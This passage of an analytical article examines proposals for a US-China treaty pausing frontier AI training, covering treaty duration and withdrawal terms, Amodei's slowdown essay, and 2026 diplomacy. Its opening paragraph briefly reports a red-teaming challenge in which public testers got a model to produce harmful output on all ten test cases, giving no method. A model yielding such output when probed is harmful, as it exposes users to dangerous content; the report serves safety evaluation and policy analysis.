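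Technical tests could narrow the experts' task. Finke describes one in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have ended too early.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan borrows from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed to any cuts, except that the AI limits would apply from the beginning.

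The plan is weak if the parties disagree. Lifting the whaling moratorium takes a large majority, but under this plan a government that wanted to resume training could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide. That would stop a single government from ending the agreement, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to let other countries bind them on this.

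Any party could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke imagined a country outside the treaty that had just acquired enough chips to catch up, and he chose four months because a developer has built a frontier data centre in about that time. The 1963 test ban requires three months' notice and the 1996 one requires six. Four months would leave the other parties little time to respond if the leaving country had prepared in secret, as the Soviet Union seems to have done before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI joined, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let any party end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan did so.

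### The politics of slowing down

Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, four months after dropping its own promise to pause. The two positions are consistent if the company thinks restraint works only when rivals share it. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AP reports that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments.

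He then ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before a model's release. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself, though he thought each side would give up relatively little by agreeing to it. A pause would be harder still, because it would halt development rather than slow it.

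The US government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these measures limits training or can be enforced in court. Two weeks before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

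In China, officials and state media saw Amodei's essay as a plan to hold their country back. He had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and the Chinese commerce ministry objected, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Targeting China's AI*, in the state-run Global Times, accused him of wanting to widen the gap with China first and negotiate afterwards. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, dismissed all the talk of slowing down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Sputnik, *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China*, 2026).

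The Chinese objection, like the Soviet one of 1961, is that a pause preserves the leader's advantage. Gan's numbers give this some support. Limiting the follower's chips or its access to the leader's methods would give the leader longer to respond. Cutting diffusion by half extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But a stronger leader also expects to win more of a race, which leaves the weaker country with less to gain from a pause. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control instead of half, cooperation ends in month 10.8. Amodei's order of events could therefore make an agreement harder to sign, even though it would be easier to police.

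Governments have moved slightly further than their public positions suggested in September. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced that month was to meet again by November and include a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calling it an AI dialogue. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Such an exchange would be a first step towards Amodei's second level, but without the obligation to test.

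Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such promise in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's words more generally, as a call to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

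### Could Washington and Beijing accept a halt?

Sceptics have the stronger evidence about what governments want now. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can control chips and still agree to an AI pause, but it has less reason to pause if it expects the controls to widen its lead. China has bought few of the chips it may still import and is building its own.

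Sceptics also point out that the 1963 treaty followed Hiroshima, the Bravo test and years of fallout, whereas an AI pause would have to come before the disaster it was meant to prevent. Advocates can reply that the AI incidents of 2026 have already changed policy. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of competing companies asked for limits, and a president who had rejected guardrails announced some. These incidents were frightening but did limited harm. A worse one might lead to stronger rules, as the missile crisis helped produce the test ban, but it could also come too late for a pause to help.

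Advocates of a pause can also cite Gan's argument that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake and few countries are involved. AI meets both conditions if the United States and China are the only countries that matter. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same advantages during the Cold War but still took five years to agree on a partial test ban, and AI negotiators would probably have less time.

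Most of the disagreement is over how dangerous the leaders think AI is. Finke assumes that governments ready to sign would fear AI as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Countries then accepted inspections they would otherwise have considered intolerably intrusive. Trump, by contrast, told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), where officials could put the guardrails into writing.
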